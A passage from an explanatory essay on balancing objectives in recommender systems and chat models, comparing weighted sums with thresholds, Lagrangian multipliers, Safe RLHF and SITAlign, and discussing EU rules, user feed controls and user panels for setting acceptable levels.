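A threshold on either objective can select B. If we maximise minutes and require at least 50% of sessions to be worthwhile, B and C qualify, and B has more minutes. If we maximise the share of worthwhile sessions and require at least 50 minutes, we also get B.

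A team that stops at the first acceptable policy could still end up with D without testing B, if it requires at least 44 minutes and 45% and tests D first.

Some engineers use only thresholds. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) presents a robotics method that sets the usual reward to zero and describes the whole task as a list of constraints. B and D would be equally good under such a design, since both meet the team's two thresholds.

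### Searching without a list of policies

A team may not have finished policies to compare. Developers train a recommender model by making small, repeated changes to its parameters, the many adjustable numbers in the model. For each objective, they calculate a gradient, the direction of change that would increase the model's error on that objective fastest, and move the parameters the opposite way. The gradients for different objectives usually point in different directions.

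Multi-gradient methods choose new weights at every step. Milojković, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, applied one to film and book recommendations. For two objectives with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the basic method works like this:

1. Find the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that makes the blend $d = \alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2$ as short as possible.
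2. If $d$ isn't zero, take a small step in the direction opposite to $d$, which reduces both errors.
3. If $d$ is zero, stop.

For example, if $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$, the shortest blend uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and gives $d = (0.4, 0.8)$. If $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 0)$, the gradients point in opposite directions and $\alpha = 1/3$ cancels them, so no small change can improve both objectives.

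A point where the gradients cancel is called Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal solution is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may be a poor solution, for example if it is only locally optimal. Milojković and colleagues calculate each gradient from a random part of the data, which takes less computation and makes the search less likely to get stuck. Since the weights keep changing, the search can also end in a dent in the Pareto front that no fixed weights would reach.

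These methods don't require the designer to pick weights in advance, a requirement that Milojković and colleagues regard as the main problem with weighted sums. But they produce a set of solutions, and someone still has to pick one. The paper's rule is to take the solution closest to an ideal point that combines the best result on each objective.

In the four-policy example, the ideal point is 60 minutes and 70%. B is closest to it at 19.7 units, followed by C at 20 and A at 30. If the team had recorded hours instead of minutes, C would have been closest by a wide margin, because differences in viewing time would have shrunk by a factor of 60. The choice of units acts as a weight, so a team can weight the objectives without noticing. Milojković and colleagues deal with a similar problem during training by dividing each gradient by the model's starting error on that objective.

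### On average, or for each user?

The service could also give A to half its users and C to the other half. If both halves have about the same number of sessions, the averages are 50 minutes and 55%, which is better than B. But half the users are still at 40%.

Whether this meets a 50% threshold depends on what the threshold applies to. Treating all users as alike, the policy with the most minutes changes as follows:

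| Where the 50% must hold | Best choice | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| On average across users | A for two-thirds of users, C for the rest | 53.3 |
| For each user, on average over time | Everyone gets A two days in three, and C on the third | 53.3 |
| For each user, every day | B for everyone | 50 |

The first two rows have the same averages, but in the first row the same people get the worse service every day. The second row is also based on the assumption that people react to A on a Tuesday as they would if they had it all week.

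Jannach's survey *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) found that most published work on balancing quality objectives balances them on average across the whole user base. Engineers will therefore probably implement a specification that just says "at least 50% worthwhile" as an average.

Averages can hide many bad results in chat assistants too. Developers commonly train these assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to write replies that this model scores highly. A variant called Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately, and maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit.

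Suppose the average harm score must not exceed zero. If two-thirds of replies score −3 and one-third score +2, the average is about −1.3, which passes even though a third of the replies are over the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and found it in practice. Near the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe. With an alternative method that penalised every unsafe reply and gave no credit for extra-safe ones, only a few replies were unsafe.

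That result favours thresholds on individual replies, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses averages. It argues that a limit on every reply would make training depend on the single worst reply, which is brittle when a model can produce an enormous number of them. A recommender can't satisfy every user either, but its designers could limit the proportion who fall below 50%.

Even an average threshold may not hold after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method that gives a probabilistic one. If policy B's estimate is 53% with a margin of error of two points, it clears a 50% threshold, but with a margin of four points the true figure could be below 50%.

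### A threshold as a weight that adjusts itself

Software usually handles a threshold by turning it into a weight and adjusting the weight until the threshold is met. The tool for this is the Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. For one threshold it is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_1(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(V_2(\pi) - k_2\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. For any fixed $\lambda$, the policy that maximises $L$ is the one that maximises the weighted sum $V_1 + \lambda V_2$, because $\lambda k_2$ is the same for every policy. After each trial period, the software updates the multiplier:

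$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(V_2 - k_2)\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size that the designer chooses. A shortfall raises $\lambda$ and a surplus lowers it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to the current multiplier.

Take the 50% threshold, start at $\lambda = 0$, and let $\eta$ be 0.02 per percentage point:

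| Week | $\lambda$ | Policy with the highest $L$ | Worthwhile sessions | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 40% | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | A | 40% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | A | 40% | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | A | 40% | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | C | 70% | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | A | 40% | +0.2 |
| 7 | 0.6 | A | 40% | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | C | 70% | −0.4 |

The multiplier never settles. From week 3 on, the service repeats a cycle of two weeks of A and one week of C, which averages exactly 50% and 53.3 minutes. This is the mixture from the previous table, and the software reaches it without anyone choosing a weight. The service never uses B, because no weight selects B. If the team stops the process in week 7 and keeps the policy that is running, it will have A, which misses the threshold by ten points.

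Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a system that keeps updating its multipliers while it runs will meet all the thresholds in the long run, provided that some policy beats every threshold with room to spare and some technical assumptions hold. The system will also do nearly as well as possible on the main objective, and the gap shrinks with the step size of the updates. But the policy in use at any one moment may be far from the best. They therefore train the system to act well under any multipliers and keep updating the multipliers after launch.

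That may suit a robot better than a video service. Users would notice if the feed changed character every few weeks, and reviewers would have to assess the whole cycle.

#### The price of a threshold

Economists call the multiplier a shadow price, because it measures how much a slightly stricter threshold would reduce the main objective. In the example, A and C tie when $\lambda$ is 0.67, so the shadow price is 0.67. Raising the threshold from 50% to 51% means using C slightly more often, which lowers average viewing from 53.3 minutes to 52.7, a loss of about 0.67 minutes. If the policy that maximises the main objective alone already meets the threshold, the shadow price is zero.

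Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, measured such prices for a chat model. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote 20 replies to each prompt, and the system kept the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. To find the right $\lambda$, they needed only 2,000 prompts and a simple search, because average harm can only fall or stay level as $\lambda$ rises. They repeated this for stricter and stricter limits on average harm, where lower scores are safer:

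| Limit on average harm | Multiplier | Average harm reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none is high enough | |

The first limit doesn't reduce the other objective, because the model already meets it. Between −4.25 and −4.50, the multiplier, which measures how much of the other objective is lost as the limit tightens, rises tenfold. At −5.00, no choice among the model's own replies is safe enough. The limits alone don't reveal the tenfold rise, so designers who set thresholds should ask for the multipliers as well.

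### When weights and thresholds agree

If the frontier never bends inward and at least one policy strictly exceeds the threshold, some weight gives the same result as the threshold. The designer can state either one and calculate the other.

Language models often meet these conditions. A model assigns probabilities to possible replies, so it can mix them in any proportion, and mixing fills in the dents. Developers also usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which gives each weight a single best policy. Chittepu and colleagues prove that under these conditions the constrained problem reduces to finding one number, $\lambda$. (The proof covers the choice between complete replies. For methods that steer a model word by word, they describe the result as a heuristic.)

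A fixed weight can fail even where mixing is possible. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. It can reach one region from the other only through the base. Moving at random between the permitted places meets both thresholds and is optimal. With weights instead of thresholds, if one region has a higher weight, the robot gains nothing by visiting the other. If both regions and the base have equal weights, the right policy gets the highest score, but so does staying in one region for ever.

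The four-policy example has the same problem at $w = 0.67$. A, C and every mixture of them tie, so the weight determines which policies to mix but not how much of each.

Weights and thresholds therefore give different results when:

- the options are separate and the best compromise lies in a dent, as B does
- the threshold must hold for every user, which rules out mixing
- several policies tie at the right weight
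- conditions change after the designer has chosen.

In the last case, a rival service raises people's expectations, and the share of worthwhile sessions falls by five percentage points under every policy, to 35% for A, 48% for B, 65% for C and 40% for D. A weighted sum still picks the same policy as before, because every score has dropped by the same amount. Under a 50% threshold, the service has to move from B to C and give up ten minutes per user. A fixed weight keeps the trade-off between minutes and worthwhile sessions constant but lets the share of worthwhile sessions fall, while a threshold protects that share however many minutes are lost. Which is better depends on whether the team is surer of the trade-off or of the minimum share.

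### When no policy passes

Thresholds can also be impossible to meet together. If the team requires 55 minutes and 60%, none of the four policies qualifies, and neither does any mixture of them. A constrained search would then return nothing, which cannot happen with a weighted sum.

Software that doesn't check for constraints that stay unmet can fail badly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated task in which one constraint stayed unmet for a long time. Its multiplier, the weight on that constraint, kept growing until it outweighed everything else, and the agent's performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers fixed this by preventing any one of them from growing without limit.

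A second experiment in the same paper produced a failure that is harder to spot. The agent could navigate to a goal under any one of the behavioural constraints, but when all of them applied together, it met every constraint and never reached the goal. A video service with a dozen limits on harm and no requirement to be interesting could fail in the same way, meeting every limit with a feed that nobody opens. When the researchers added a threshold for success at the main task, the agent learned to meet it along with all the behavioural constraints.

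Some recommenders relax their thresholds when no item meets them all. Jannach describes systems that automatically drop some of a user's stated preferences in this case, so someone who asks for a cheap hotel in the city centre might see a cheap one further out. This resembles the last step of Simon's procedure. Automatic relaxation suits hotel preferences better than safety limits, which a team would not want software to loosen on its own.

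### SITAlign: thresholds inside a chat model

The best-known attempt to build a chat system on Simon's idea is SITAlign ("satisficing inference-time alignment"). Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues presented it in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) at the machine-learning conference ICML. It maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach an acceptable level. This is constrained optimisation, so the system doesn't stop at the first acceptable reply.

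The researchers first tested whether replies needed only to be "good enough" on harmlessness. They had a language model reply to prompts from a safety dataset, scored the replies with an automatic harmlessness model on a scale from −36 to 0, and used GPT-4 to label which ones were harmless. GPT-4 labelled more than 90% of the replies scoring above −12 as harmless, which the researchers took as a sign that higher scores were unnecessary. But if the figure were just over 90%, almost one reply in ten would still be harmful, which is a high rate for a public service.

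A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. SITAlign changes the choice of each token and leaves the model's parameters alone. At every step it does the following:

1. Take ten likely next tokens from the original model.
2. For each token and each objective, estimate the final score by having a model complete the reply and scoring the result.
3. Calculate a multiplier for each threshold.
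4. Adjust the original probabilities in favour of tokens with better weighted scores, and draw the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

If $p_0(z)$ is the original probability of token $z$, and $Q_i(z)$ is the estimated final score on objective $i$, the new probability is proportional to

$$p_0(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_1(z) + \lambda_2 Q_2(z) + \dots + \lambda_n Q_n(z)}{\beta}\right).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the system closer to the original model.

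Here is one step with invented numbers. A user has asked about sleeping tablets, $\beta$ is 1, and the model is choosing between two ways to start its reply:

| Next token | Original probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" | 0.6 | 2 | −15 |
| "Ask" | 0.4 | 1 | −5 |

With no threshold, the formula gives "Take" a probability of 0.80, and expected harmlessness is −13.0. Meeting a threshold of −12 requires a multiplier of about 0.056, which lowers the probability of "Take" to 0.70. The system will still choose "Take" seven times in ten, even though the resulting reply scores −15, because SITAlign applies its thresholds to an expected value and not to each reply.

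This approach needs no retraining, so an operator could set different thresholds for different users or tasks. But it needs a lot of computation. With ten candidate tokens and two objectives, a reply of 200 tokens takes at least 4,000 trial completions. To save time, SITAlign approximates the multipliers using a method that is most accurate when they are close to zero. Chittepu and colleagues found multipliers as high as 17 close to the strictest limit a model could meet, so the approximation is probably least reliable where thresholds are hardest to satisfy.

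#### The results

Chehade and colleagues tested SITAlign on three tasks, using open models with about seven billion parameters:

| Task | Maximised | Held to a threshold | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering safety-related prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Zephyr-7B-β |
| General conversation | Helpfulness | Humour | MPT-7B-Chat |
| Summarising | Quality of the summary | Faithfulness to the text | Minotaur-7B |

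GPT-4 compared each reply with one from the original model, scoring both from 1 to 10 on the objective being evaluated. The "win-tie rate" is the share of replies that scored at least as high as the original model's. In all three tasks, the researchers set the threshold at a 50% win-tie rate on the constrained objective.

The main baseline was multi-objective decoding (MOD), which also adjusts each token but combines the objectives in a weighted sum. SITAlign had a higher win-tie rate than MOD on the maximised objective in every task, by 22.3% for helpfulness on the safety prompts and by about 10% for helpfulness in the humour task. When the researchers raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, while the win-tie rate on the constrained objective rose slightly and then levelled off.

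MOD, however, did better on the constrained objectives. It was less helpful but more harmless, so the two systems may be at different points on the same frontier, like B and C. By the theory above, a weighted sum with the right weight should come close to what a threshold achieves in a language model. A stronger test would lower MOD's weight on harmlessness until it also reached a 50% win-tie rate, and then compare helpfulness. SITAlign might still do better, because it recalculates its multipliers at every token while MOD's weights stay fixed. Until someone runs that comparison, the 22.3% mainly shows that SITAlign works as designed.

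The threshold was low. A 50% win-tie rate counts ties as successes and still allows half the replies to be less harmless than the original model's.

GPT-4 also did all the judging, including in the experiment that motivated the −12 threshold. Chittepu and colleagues checked a related judge, GPT-4o-mini, and found a correlation of 0.73 between its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.13 for models trained to score each one separately. A judge that doesn't clearly separate the two will tend to understate trade-offs. GPT-4 ranked SITAlign and MOD in opposite orders on the two objectives, so it can't have treated the objectives as identical, but the size of the gap is less certain than a figure like 22.3% suggests. Seven-billion-parameter models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may gain less from steering.

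Chehade and colleagues list a lower risk of over-optimisation among the benefits of their approach, SITAlign, but they ran no experiment on it and, in their conclusion, leave it to future research. SITAlign still maximises its main objective subject to the thresholds.

### The case against thresholds

Someone who prefers to optimise can object that a threshold gives no credit for improvements beyond it and rejects options that fall just short. With the 50% threshold, C gets no credit for being 17 points better than B. Suppose the team tests a fifth policy, E, with 59 minutes and 49.9% worthwhile sessions. The rule rejects E in favour of B, although E has nine more minutes and misses the threshold by a tenth of a point, which is less than the survey could reliably measure. A weight would count every point equally, whether above or below 50%.

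Weighted sums have sudden jumps too. At $w = 0.66$ the original four-policy example gives A, and at 0.67 it gives C, with 20 fewer minutes and 30 more points. Few teams could defend their weight to two decimal places. A threshold is easier to argue about, because "at least half of sessions should be worth the user's time" means something to people who have never seen the formula. (How to choose the level is a separate problem.)

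The complaint about near misses has a technical answer, which is to charge for shortfalls in proportion to their size:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = V_1(\pi) - \mu \max\bigl(0,\; k_2 - V_2(\pi)\bigr).$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a penalty of this kind, which is zero whenever the policy meets the threshold. With $\mu = 2$, A loses 20 points for its ten-point shortfall and scores 40, so B wins among the original four with 50. B wins for any $\mu$ above 1, so this formula selects the policy that no weighted sum could, and $\mu$ doesn't need to be set precisely. When E is added with $\mu$ still at 2, it loses only 0.2 points for its near miss and wins with 58.8.

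The objection that a threshold gives no credit for improvement above it is harder to answer, and its force depends on the objective. SITAlign's experiments suggest that a higher harmlessness score brings little benefit after a certain point, at least as judged by GPT-4. The benefit of worthwhile sessions doesn't obviously level off in the same way, since 70% is plainly better for users than 53%. A designer who believes that can instead maximise worthwhile sessions, with a threshold at the 40 minutes the company needs to cover its costs, which selects C. The objection then applies to minutes, and the company has to decide whether it minds giving no credit for minutes beyond 40.

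## Deciding what level is acceptable and who decides

The 50% threshold for worthwhile sessions was an invented number, and a real team would have to justify its own. It can do so in four ways, which may lead to different policies. Take the same four policies, and suppose that the service currently runs D, with 45 minutes and 45% worthwhile sessions. As before, the team picks the policy with the most minutes among those that meet the threshold:

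| Source of the threshold | Invented finding | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present level | D scores 45% | 45% | B |
| What users say they accept | The typical user wants at least 60% | 60% | C |
| Known harm | People below 33% sleep noticeably worse | 33% | A |
| The point where gains become expensive | There is no such point up to 70% | 70% | C |

**The present level** is easy to measure, and people who disagree about the right level can often agree on "no worse than now". But if the service has spent years maximising watch time, a 45% share of worthwhile sessions may already be a bad result, and it would still be acceptable under that rule. The baseline also needs a fixed date. If the team compares each change only with the previous version and tolerates a small loss each time, the share can fall a long way even though every change passes.

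**A level that users say they accept** comes from the people affected, but they disagree with each other. Suppose a survey asks for the highest acceptable number of unplanned late nights a week, and 35% of users answer none, 30% one, 20% two and 15% three or more. The median answer is one, which is too many for the 35% who answered none. People also answer without knowing what they would have to give up. Someone who wants 80% of sessions to be worthwhile may not want the smaller catalogue that would achieve it.

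**A level tied to known harm** is best justified when the evidence shows a clear turning point. SITAlign's −12 was meant to be such a level. But if each lost half-hour of sleep does about as much harm as the one before, no number separates safe from harmful. A level that is safe for the average user may also be unsafe for people who find it hardest to stop. Avoiding harm is also a low standard, because the 33% threshold permits A, under which most sessions aren't worth the user's time.

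**The point where further gains require much larger sacrifices** depends on the shadow price. In the chat-model experiment where the multiplier rose tenfold between two harm limits, a designer might stop at the looser one. The four policies have no such point. Moving from A to B loses 0.77 minutes per percentage point, while moving from B to C loses only 0.59, so further gains require smaller sacrifices as the threshold rises. This method also measures losses in minutes, which matter most to the company, but a protection can be necessary even if it loses many of them.

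Where there is good evidence of harm, it should probably set the minimum, with the present level as a fallback where there isn't.

### When no policy meets every threshold

Thresholds from different sources can easily be impossible to meet together. Suppose the team has three, in order of importance, and three new candidate strategies:

| | Users with no unplanned late night this week | Worthwhile sessions | Minutes per user per day |
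|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 80% | 60% | 50 |
| F | 82% | 62% | 30 |
| G | 81% | 55% | 42 |
| H | 76% | 57% | 48 |

None of them passes. Three reasonable rules pick three different winners.

The team can *rank the thresholds* by importance. It first keeps the policies that meet the most important threshold, F and G, and then keeps those that also meet the second, which leaves only F. (If neither had met the second, the team would keep whichever came closest.) The team therefore chooses F, although it falls 20 minutes short.

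Another rule is to relax the least important threshold first, but only down to a floor. Suppose the team decides in advance that it can lower the minutes threshold to 40 and then the worthwhile threshold to 50%, in steps of five, but can't change the late-night threshold. Nothing passes when the minutes threshold drops to 45 and then 40, but G passes once the worthwhile threshold drops to 55%. Without a floor on minutes, the team would have kept lowering that threshold to 30 and chosen F, as under the first rule.

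*Minimise the worst shortfall.* Measure each shortfall as a fraction of its threshold, and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; k_i - V_i(\pi)\bigr)}{k_i}.$$

F's worst shortfall is 40% (20 minutes out of 50), G's is 16% and H's is 5%. H is the best option by this measure, although it misses all three thresholds.

The third rule's result depends on how the threshold is worded. "At least 80% of users with no unplanned late night" means the same as "at most 20% with one". With H, 24% of users have one and 76% don't, so H misses the first threshold by 5% of its value (76 against 80) and the second by 20% (24 against 20). The rule selects G when the second wording is used.

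Ranking suits limits on serious harm, because no amount of extra viewing can justify an exception. It can also give up a lot on lower priorities for a tiny gain on the top one, and a company might not survive F. Minimising the worst shortfall works better when the thresholds matter about equally and are rough targets. Relaxing in steps falls between the two, and works only if the team writes down the order and the floors before it sees any results. Otherwise the team will tend to treat whichever threshold its favourite policy fails as the least important.

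The team can also reject all three candidates, keep the current system and look for others, as Simon's house seller looked for more buyers. This is usually right when the threshold they failed protects people from harm and the current system meets it.

### Companies

Companies set acceptable levels whenever they decide what results a change needs before launch. If YouTube had rejected any change that caused an early loss of watch time, it would have ended its demotion of tabloid-style videos before the benefits appeared.

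A company knows its own system best and can run experiments on it. But it earns money from viewing and loses little when a viewer sleeps badly, so it has a reason to set a low acceptable level for sleep or not to measure sleep at all. Outsiders can't easily check a launch criterion they never see.

### Legal limits

The European Union's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) gives public authorities some say in what level of risk is acceptable. Very large platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their design, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act covers risks to mental and physical wellbeing, and platforms must reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to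 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings about design and wellbeing:

- On 6 February, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. It wanted effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and changes to the recommender.
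- On 10 July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it raised similar objections against Meta. It wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and a recommender less oriented towards engagement.
- On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), it objected to "rabbit holes", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them.

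The November finding deals most directly with the ranking formula. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

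These findings are preliminary. The companies can reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Boston 25 News reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The Armenian news site mitk.am reports in *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026) that this is the Commission's fifth accusation against TikTok under EU rules and that none had led to a fine.

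None of this gives designers a numerical threshold. The European Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. A team can measure both, but if it cuts minors' night-time use by a fifth, it can't tell whether that is enough. The European Board for Digital Services could have helped with its first report on systemic risks, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report for not identifying best practices, which the Digital Services Act requires it to do, and for mostly summarising what was already public.

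The vagueness also makes the rules easier to contest. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the values the Act protects as vaguely defined and contestable, and *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable too. A fixed numerical limit would have its own problems, since it would be the same for a messaging app and a video feed, and companies could aim to stay just within it.

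Removing viewing time from the formula restricts an input to the system, whereas a threshold applies to its results. An auditor can check this restriction by inspecting the code, without a survey. But a feed that relies on likes could still lead someone into a rabbit hole, and people who watch without pressing any buttons would get worse recommendations. A regulator that cares about results would still have to measure how often vulnerable users see repeated harmful content.

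Australia's proposal leaves more of the choice to users. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* reported on 9 September 2026 that the "my feed, my way" plan would require platforms to let people opt out of the algorithm and see mainly posts from friends, family and pages they follow. Companies would also face fines if they failed to protect under-18s from harmful content.

A switch that turns off personalised recommendations may get little use. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, cited by eNCA, one in five said they would turn them off. The EU already requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and a Commission official said that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose it, according to mitk.am. The survey figure is a hundred times higher, but the two figures cover different people and services, and some TikTok users may not know the option exists. An all-or-nothing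 switch is also a crude way to set a level, because someone who wants fewer late nights may not want to lose every personalised recommendation.

### Controls for users

Newer controls let people be more specific. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Language models interpret the text, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. But Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals, so users may not get what they ask for. TikTok's topic controls don't remove a subject entirely either.

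*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Princeton and the Swiss university EPFL, presents a system that gives users more control by letting them build their own feeds on the social network Bluesky. The user says broadly what the feed is for, picks the sources, writes prompts about what to include or leave out, and chooses the ranking priorities, all of which can be revised later. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) describes research at Princeton on the effects of such control.

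*Looks Can Be Deceiving* (Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto, 2023) tested whether people choose the kinds of films they ask for. In each of eight rounds, 106 participants saw two lists side by side. One ranked films only by relevance (how well they matched the participant's taste). The other also counted novelty and diversity, using weights that participants could change with sliders after every round. Each of two methods produced this mixed list in four of the rounds. Participants marked the films they would consider watching that night and gave each list up to five stars.

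Participants preferred the relevance-only list, rating it 3.20 on average, compared with 2.34 and 2.68 for the two kinds of mixed list. Even within the mixed lists, they picked films that were less novel and less diverse than the average film on offer. Those who had asked for relatively little diversity picked more films from the mixed lists (3.28 per list compared with 2.51) and rated those lists higher. But people who had asked for a lot of diversity didn't learn to ask for less.

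Dokoupil and colleagues suggest that participants overstated their wish for diversity, but they also found signs of misunderstanding. The system calculated diversity from how differently other people had rated the films. Participants who called their recommendations "diverse" had mainly seen films that scored higher on *novelty*. Users can't accurately express a preference with a slider if they take its label to mean something other than what the software measures.

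One result supports the stated preferences. Participants who took a larger share of their picks from the mixed lists in the first two rounds rated later recommendations at 2.92, compared with 2.61 for the others. Early variety might therefore lead people to rate later recommendations more highly. But participants chose how much to pick from the mixed lists, so the difference may reflect their tastes. All eight rounds also took place without a break, so the study didn't test longer-term effects.

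A follow-up tested whether the control itself affects what people ask for. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, gave 121 people one of four interfaces for six rounds. The weights add up to 1, apart from rounding:

| Interface | Relevance | Diversity | Novelty | Rating of the mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 2.74 |
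| Sliders, with relevance secretly increased | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 2.95 |
| Choices from "less" to "more" | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Virtual coins to share out | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 2.57 |

The groups started with similar weights, but people with coins eventually asked for less relevance than the others and liked the results least. A threshold based on users' slider settings therefore partly reflects the slider itself, as well as what users find acceptable. Participants in this study also preferred the relevance-only list, by 3.36 stars to 2.78.

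The second row describes a mild deception, in which the software overrode people's settings for their own good, with no clear benefit. It took the weights they had set, raised relevance by half and rescaled the total. Ratings were slightly higher than when the software used the weights as set, but the difference could be chance. In the final questionnaire, the participants whose settings were changed agreed significantly less that the films matched their interests.

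### When an instruction and later behaviour disagree

Suppose the tired viewer presses "not interested" on true crime one morning, then watches a whole true-crime episode at midnight a week later. Should the system follow the instruction or the behaviour?

The effect of a viewer's instruction depends first on how it enters the formula. The original episode scored 28 minutes, against 7.2 for the science clip. If "not interested" halves the score for true crime, the episode still wins with 14, so the recommendation stays the same. If the instruction sets a threshold of zero true-crime recommendations, the clip plays instead. Meta combines instructions with other signals, which resembles the first method.

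Those who would follow the instruction point out that watching is ambiguous. A person may finish a video out of enjoyment or fear, or to check whether it is true. Trattner imagines someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. If some viewing comes from the impulsive self in the two-selves model, letting behaviour cancel instructions would let that self decide. In the Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, and one of his examples is exploiting their focus on the short term.

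People who favour following behaviour can cite the film studies, in which people asked for variety and then picked familiar films. Instructions also go out of date. Someone who blocked running videos after an injury may have recovered and forgotten the setting. Most people never give instructions, so a system has to learn from behaviour anyway.

Trattner proposes a compromise that depends on what the person asked for. A request to pause or remove a subject should hold for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to behaviour. This also fits the film studies, which tested preferences about the overall mix and did not test requests to rule a subject out. If the system wrongly honours a removal, the user misses some videos they might have liked but can still search for them, whereas if it wrongly ignores one, the user sees what they asked to avoid. When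 behaviour conflicts with a removal, the software can ask the user whether to keep the removal in place.

The argument is weaker for requests to see *more* of something. If a person with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, following the instruction could seriously harm them, so a threshold based on harm should still apply.

A reviewer can test these promises by removing a topic from a set of test accounts, watching a few related videos, and counting how often the topic returns before the period ends. For "show less", the reviewer can compare that count with the count from similar accounts that gave no instruction. Trattner recommends tests like these, but cautions that they would show only whether the controls work, not whether they improve anyone's mental health.

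### Panels of users

Users can't set every acceptable level through individual controls, because most people leave the defaults alone and some choices, such as how much reach to give new producers, affect everyone at once. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats explicit preferences as the most robust evidence of what people want in the long run, but notes that only a fraction of users adopt controls. It also suggests that a small group of users could study in depth how a recommender might serve long-term value, and that the platform could then apply their conclusions to everyone.

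For the video service, a panel might work like this:

1. Draw 100 users at random, and pay them for their time.
2. Show them policies A to D, with the minutes and worthwhile sessions that each one delivers.
3. Let them question the engineers, a sleep researcher and some producers, then discuss the options in small groups.
4. Ask each member for the lowest acceptable share of worthwhile sessions, and which threshold to relax first if no policy passes.

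Before choosing a higher level, the members would know what must be given up to reach it, which people answering a survey wouldn't. They also wouldn't earn anything from extra minutes of use, as the company's managers would.

If 60 of the panel's 100 members accept B, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the result can't show whether a narrow or a large majority of users would accept it. After a weekend with a sleep researcher, the members may also no longer think like other users. That is partly the purpose of a panel, but it makes it harder to present their conclusions as what users want. The company also influences the result by deciding which policies to show. A panel that sees only A and D can't choose B, so its members should be able to ask for options that the engineers haven't yet built.

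## Limiting how hard the system optimises

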